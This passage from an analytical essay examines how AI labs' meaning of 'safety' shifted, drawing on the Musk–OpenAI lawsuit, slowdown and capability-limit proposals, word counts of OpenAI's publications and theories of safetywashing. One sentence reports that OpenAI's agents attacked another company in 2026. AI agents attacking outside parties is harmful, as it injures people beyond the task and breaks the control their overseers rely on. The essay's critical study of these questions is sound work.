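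Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the verdict left open the central question of how far a nonprofit can restructure itself after making commitments to its donors and the public. Even a ruling on that question would have settled only part of the argument about the founding words. A judge can decide whether a charity misused its assets, but neither side asked this judge to rule on whether an AGI is safer with many owners or with one careful developer.

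Musk vowed to appeal, writing that the verdict created "a precedent to loot charities". He would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before he could win a ruling on the founders' promises.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute drew a harsher conclusion from the testimony. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" he asked Axios. "It's power." The evidence supports the less sweeping conclusion that the founders wanted power, but that several of them also worried, sometimes in the same email, about what another founder would do with it.

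### Slowing down together

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was publicly preparing for AI systems to do much of its research. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki wrote that these systems might be doing a significant fraction of that work by March 2028. They wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". As in April, safety and alignment were listed separately.

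Hassabis proposed industry standards the same year. In DeepMind's early days he had hoped that one careful team would build AGI, but common standards are meant for a field in which several companies build it. Standards for what a company may launch would address safety in the release sense. To deal with misalignment, standards would also have to cover training, since a dangerous system could do harm inside the lab. Either kind would reduce the pressure to race, because a careful company loses less when its rivals have to meet the same requirements.

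A coordinated slowdown would need an agreed point at which to slow. The labs could set a limit on how capable AI may become and require each lab to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing that limit. This would serve safety in the misalignment sense, and a lab that kept to the limit would not fall behind rivals that did the same.

Such a limit would fit less well with what Altman wrote about power in April. If the labs decided among themselves how capable to let AI become, a few companies would be making one of the most important decisions about AI.

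OpenAI's language about control has a similar gap. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki wrote that powerful systems must stay "subject to human control". A superintelligence that obeyed one chief executive would meet that condition, even though the power sense of safety is meant to prevent such a system.

A limit would also need a way to measure capability. One simple candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a random choice among eight equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean, so a lower score means better prediction. Labs can compute it easily and compare models on the same text if they divide the text into words or parts of words in the same way.

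But a model's capability depends on more than how well it predicts text, so a lab under such a limit could game the measure. For instance, it might make a model worse at predicting the test passages without reducing its ability to write software or plan an attack.

A lab could also use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and earning rewards for success. This can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab at the limit could keep making its models stronger.

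## Counting and explaining the change

A few emails and launch posts, picked from ten years of them, can support almost any theory of how the use of the word "safety" changed. Counting every use of the word partly avoids this problem. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its research publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025, to study how the company wrote about ethics and related subjects.

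They tracked 75 concepts year by year, treating related words such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one. They used software to group phrases with similar meanings and then labelled the groups themselves. They also read the articles and papers most likely to discuss ethics.

### From 24 mentions to 687

These are the yearly counts for the web articles, which OpenAI writes for the general public.

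| Year | "Safe", "safety", "safely" | "Risk" | "Alignment" | "Ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 18 | 3 |

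OpenAI rarely mentioned ethics by name. Only 16 of the 424 web articles used any form of the word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose old job title at Uber included it. The word was more common in the research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors.

Meanwhile OpenAI applied the word "safety" to more and more things. In its first years it wrote about a "concrete safety problem". From 2020 to 2022 it added phrases like "safety bounty" and "safety incident", and by 2025 it was writing about the "safety check" and "safety testing". Wilfley and colleagues found that phrases about engineering, governance, security and transparency overlapped heavily in the web articles, with safety as the "gravitational hub", but stayed further apart in the research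 publications. They concluded that on the website "safety" had absorbed neighbouring concerns and become a signal for "compliance, governance, and evaluation". OpenAI's April 2023 post on its approach to safety, for example, covered children, privacy and factual errors.

### What the counts leave open

Wilfley and colleagues studied only OpenAI, so their figures don't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind changed similarly. They also didn't adjust the counts for the number of articles. If OpenAI published five times as many articles in 2024 as in 2022, the count for "safe" would have risen fivefold even if the word appeared just as often in each article.

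The other columns provide a rough check. Between 2022 and 2024, "safe" and its variants rose nearly elevenfold and "risk" almost ninefold, but "alignment" fell from 57 to 40. More articles alone would have raised all three. The extra mentions of safety were therefore probably not mainly about misalignment, and the phrases suggest that many were about release. However, OpenAI also used "alignment" for products that followed customers' instructions, and the count may leave out "superalignment" because it is a single word.

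Mentions of Safety Gym inflated the 2019 peak of 121. OpenAI released this software that year to test whether an AI agent can learn a task without doing damage along the way. The count of 143 for "policy" in 2017 is also misleading, because OpenAI mostly used the word that year in its technical sense of a rule by which an AI agent chooses its actions.

Combining "safe" with "safely" hides changes like those in OpenAI's tax returns, where the two words appeared and disappeared at different times. The zero for 2015 is also misleading. OpenAI's launch post contained "safely" when published that December, but the word later disappeared from the copy on its website, which Wilfley and colleagues evidently counted. A company can change the results of a study like this one by editing its own archive beforehand.

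Wilfley and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had absorbed ethics into safety, but OpenAI didn't use the word "ethics" in any of the web articles from before 2019, so "safety" can hardly have replaced it. It is more plausible that "safety" took over subjects that academics would discuss as ethics, such as bias. The counts alone also can't establish their finding of "significant ethics washing". Ethics washing means using moral language to improve a company's reputation without letting it limit what the company does. Establishing that would require comparing OpenAI's words with its conduct, which they leave to future work.

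### Did the founders learn from events?

Word counts don't explain why the meaning changed. Three explanations are worth testing because they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders learned from events | A new meaning follows an event, and people with different interests draw the same lesson | The new meaning came before the event |
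| Commercial interest reshaped the word | A new meaning appears when a lab needs it to raise money or sell something | A lab gives up money for the sake of safety |
| People who disagreed left | Each person's meaning stays the same, and a lab's meaning changes when people leave | Someone changes meaning without changing jobs |

OpenAI's statements about misuse fit the first explanation fairly well. In 2022, OpenAI said that experience with GPT-3's customers had changed its view of which misuse mattered most.

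In June 2024 Sutskever planned to release nothing before superintelligence, but by November 2025 he thought people needed to see powerful AI in stages. Loyalty doesn't explain the change, since it brought him closer to the position of OpenAI, which he had left. But his investors would presumably also like to see a product, so he wasn't arguing against his own interests.

The events of 2026 fit as well. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. The three were rivals with different interests, and Altman and Musk had been opponents in court that spring, but they had drawn a similar lesson, at least in what they said.

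The change in OpenAI's view of openness came too early for this explanation. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch and three years before GPT-2, Sutskever told the other founders that they should become less open. OpenAI had not yet built anything dangerous enough to learn from. If he learned from anything, it was Scott Alexander's essay, so the founders changed their minds because of an argument. Zuckerberg's change is also hard to attribute to events. In 2024 he defended publishing model weights as the safer course, and a year later he gave safety as a reason to withhold some, without citing anything that had happened in between.

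### Did money change the word?

The journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! that she spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, and she published the first profile of the company the next year. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, she argues that OpenAI's mission is "so vague that it can be interpreted and reinterpreted" by whoever wants to concentrate talent, money and computing power. She lists six meanings the mission had between 2015 and 2024, as quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*. The first was being a nonprofit that open-sourced its research, and the last was giving people AI tools "for free (or at a great price)".

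Her list is a little too neat. The 2016 entry, Sutskever's private email about sharing the fruits of AI, is evidence that the founders meant something narrower than they wrote in their launch post, not that the mission had changed within a month. OpenAI also kept the clause about financial return in its tax filings until the one for 2023, years after it began selling GPT-3. But each of the last three meanings came with a product (GPT-3's interface, ChatGPT and GPT-4o), as we would expect from the commercial explanation.

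*AI Generated Business* (AI Now Institute, 2024) suggests that the mission mattered so much to OpenAI because the company had little to sell and no business model worked out in advance. It pointed investors, partners and the public to its pursuit of AGI instead. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Hao's book, notes that when OpenAI stopped publicising many of its methods, its leaders said they were protecting humanity rather than trade secrets. Keeping the methods secret could also protect OpenAI's commercial interests.

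Hao extended the argument to the whole industry in an interview with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*. She compared the labs to the British, Dutch and French empires, each of which justified its expansion by claiming to be morally better than the others. This is a hostile but fairly accurate description of the race sense of safety. Every lab that has argued that a careful lab should win the race has believed itself to be careful. But one lab may really be more careful than another.

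Some decisions count against the commercial explanation. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, even though both delays could have helped its rivals. A defender could reply that restraint attracts staff and good publicity, but then almost any decision would fit the explanation. A more useful version predicts that labs will restrain themselves briefly, and seldom when they would lose their competitive position by doing so. Both of Anthropic's decisions fit that version, because the company released Claude once rivals had caught up and its training delay was short.

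Governments, which had no chatbots to sell, also widened the meaning of "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights placed discrimination and bias under safety. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) examined her definition critically. OpenAI's mentions of safety rose most steeply in 2023 and 2024, and the company may partly have been adopting the language of the officials who were about to regulate it. That would be a commercial motive in a sense, but not the one Hao describes.

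Hao has also become harsher about the founders since the book, where she wrote that the mission may have begun as sincere idealism. She later told Big Think that Altman and Musk had an egotistical motive from the start, which was to dominate AI development in Google's place. Altman's 2015 wish for "someone other than Google" to build AI first fits that account, but it also fits the worry in his blog post three months earlier that superhuman machines might end humanity.

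In the same interview, she said she had thought talk of doom and utopia was just rhetoric until she met people at the labs whose voices trembled as they described AI killing everyone they loved. If many of the staff are sincere, commercial interest can influence what a lab means by safety without making people lie. A company can promote sincere people whose idea of safety allows the next product and refuse computing power to those whose idea doesn't. That would also explain why some of those refused it leave.

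### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the title as a name for misleading claims about safety. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. The oil company Chevron, for example, spent little on maintaining a butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl's example from AI was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter recalled often hearing the term among people working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may not have been the first to use it.

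Scholl did not think that everyone who does this is lying. Hotels ask guests to reuse their towels, which probably helps the environment slightly, and some of the people who put up the signs surely care. But hotels might care less if water were cheaper. Similarly, one can ask whether an AI lab would still call something a safety measure if it brought in no customers. OpenAI's InstructGPT doesn't settle the question, because customers preferred it to the original GPT-3. The Superalignment team brought in no revenue, and its members reportedly had trouble getting the processors OpenAI had promised.

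Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety tests really measure safety. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which is easy in a field they called "poorly defined and inconsistently measured". A model that gives fewer wrong answers is safer in one respect, but it may just be more capable. OpenAI's later definition of safety makes this accusation hard even to state. If usefulness is part of safety, then by its own definition a company can accurately call a more useful model safer.

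### The people who left

If the meaning of "safety" changed only because people who disagreed left, each founder's own view should have stayed the same. Some founders' views did, including Legg's. He worried about misaligned AI in 2011 and signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023. Sutskever wrote about building a safe AI in 2016, ran a team on controlling superintelligence in 2023 and named a company after the same aim in 2024. He changed his mind about how to release AI, but his view of the main danger stayed the same.

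Hao's account of GPT-2 also supports this explanation. She told Big Think that the decision to withhold the model was the first clash between two camps inside OpenAI. The "doomers", who feared extinction, wanted to advance quickly but release nothing until they had made the technology safe. The "boomers", who expected AI to make everyone rich and happy, resented the criticism OpenAI received for withholding a model they didn't think was dangerous. Amodei's group left less than two years after the announcement, and the company began to describe product releases as a way to make AI safe.

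A company can lose many of the people who used a word in one sense and still use it more than ever in another. OpenAI's website mentioned safety more often in 2024 than in any other year Wilfley and colleagues counted, the same year Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company dissolved their team.

Departures explain why there are so many labs, and part of OpenAI's change, better than they explain how the most powerful founders used the word "safety". Altman has led OpenAI for most of its existence, and at different times he has emphasised extinction, concentrated power, gradual release, and competition with authoritarian states. Musk drafted a warning against concentrated power in 2015, then founded xAI on a theory about how to keep a machine from killing people, and by 2026 he no longer wanted to stop AI development. Anthropic's view of stopping development also changed between 2023 and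 2026, while Amodei remained in charge.

The private evidence about individuals is also biased, because the two sides in Musk's lawsuit chose which of OpenAI's early emails to release. The lawsuit was about money, control and openness, so they were most likely to release messages about those subjects. The founders may have discussed misalignment far more often than the released emails suggest. No lawsuit has made DeepMind or Anthropic publish a comparable collection, so their founders may look more consistent only because outsiders have read fewer of their emails. The most trustworthy passages are those that embarrass the side that released them, such as Sutskever and Brockman's remarks in "Honest Thoughts" about their own shares.

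### Vague on purpose?

The gap between OpenAI's launch post and its private emails may be an example of what Eric Eisenberg, an American communication scholar, called strategic ambiguity, the deliberate use of unclear language. In a 1984 paper on how organisations communicate, he argued that clarity is not always the best policy, because people in organisations have several aims that often conflict. People who notice the gap often conclude that the founders deceived the public, and strategic ambiguity would be a less damning explanation.

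Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, explain the main uses Eisenberg saw for ambiguity. It allows people who disagree about details to agree on something more abstract, an organisation to change its goals while its members still feel that it is continuous with its past, and leaders to reject an awkward interpretation later without losing face. He insisted that ambiguity depends on the speaker and listeners as well as the text, so even a detailed statement can be ambiguous if its audiences understand it differently.

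Researchers have since found the same thing happening with individual words. New Zealand's government used "sustainability" across a series of documents on biotechnology, which made its message look coherent. In a merger, negotiators removed details about which services each site would provide from successive drafts so that everyone could sign comfortably. Similarly, in OpenAI's launch post, the single word "safely" replaced the drafts' warnings against concentrated power.

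If the founders were deceiving the public, their private messages should contain a definite plan that contradicts the public one, whereas if they were being ambiguous, the messages should contain disagreement or unsettled questions. The evidence on who would control AGI favours ambiguity, because the founders nearly broke up in 2017 over that question, which the launch post had left unanswered. The evidence on openness is mixed. Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to publish, which suggests the question was unsettled, but by January 2016 Sutskever and Musk had accepted a narrower meaning of "open" than most readers would have guessed.

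Altman promised Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. That promise was too clear to excuse as strategic ambiguity.

Ambiguity can be unethical too. Cappellaro and colleagues describe research on tobacco industry managers, who used incomplete and biased information to make it harder for the public to judge the risks. By that standard, ambiguity is acceptable when it offers people another interpretation of complete and unbiased information. The launch post falls in between, because its readers could see the word "safely" but didn't know about the proposed rule for the board.

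Ambiguity also tends to work better at the start of a project than later, when people have to act on it and discover that they disagree. OpenAI's founders and staff united around "safely" and "safety" until they had to decide who would run the company, whether to publish GPT-2 and how fast to sell its successors. When such disagreements arise, somebody has to settle what the words mean, usually the person in charge. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a 1996 case study of a small design company whose managers communicated vaguely. Employees were in theory free to interpret the messages for themselves, but in practice they followed the interpretation their managers wanted. Strategic ambiguity may therefore explain the founding texts better than deceit does, and still support Hao's point about who benefits from a vague mission.

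### Whose safety?

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's AI Bill of Rights, raised a different objection in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They observed that large AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They argued that technical research alone was not enough, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers.

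Less than a year later Leike made almost the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was neglecting research on future systems in favour of products. Both complaints can be right, since a company can underfund both kinds of safety. But people tend to notice when a lab neglects the kind they care about, so a critic's complaint is weak evidence about which meaning of safety the lab prefers.

Nelson wanted "AI safety" to include more people's concerns, but others thought it already included too many. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana said that mixing extinction with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures was a "purposeful confusion of terms". He was dismissive of the second problem, but he was right that the two need different experts and remedies. A broad term also lets a lab answer a question about one danger by citing its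 record on another.

### One programme or four?

The four senses of "safety" can reasonably be said to belong together. People are not safe if a lab solves alignment but lets a dictator take its model, or if a lab shares power widely over a machine nobody can control. Releasing products gradually can reveal faults while they are still small. A careful lab near the front of the field can do all of this and influence other labs. OpenAI's Charter sets out roughly this programme on one page, and Amodei's 2026 essays give a longer version that includes a lead for democracies, time for alignment research and limits on what governments may do with AI.

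Some academic critics of the labs agree that the concerns are compatible. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* found "significant overlap" in the outcomes that rival groups of researchers want from AI. In November 2023, Lazar helped to organise a workshop at Stanford for safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability (reported in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, he left convinced that integrating different perspectives was the best hope for setting goals like "safety". Participants also discussed giving community groups a role in AI's development, which the labs' own programmes mostly leave out.

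Even aims that are usually compatible can conflict, and a lab then needs a rule for which comes first. Brockman proposed something like this in January 2018, when he ranked extinction as worse than losing to a rival. OpenAI put part of that rule into its Charter three months later, when it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. But the promise didn't cover a race against careless rivals, and the Charter had no general rule for conflicts between its aims.

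Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are harder to reconcile. In February it argued that a careful lab that stopped alone might make the world less safe, and in the autumn it slowed down alone. The company could say that it would keep its place at the front if it slowed down for six weeks, but would lose it in an open-ended pause. Under that rule, a lab waits for as long as its competitive position allows. This makes the four senses of "safety" coherent, but how far a lab pursues the other three then depends on its position in the race.
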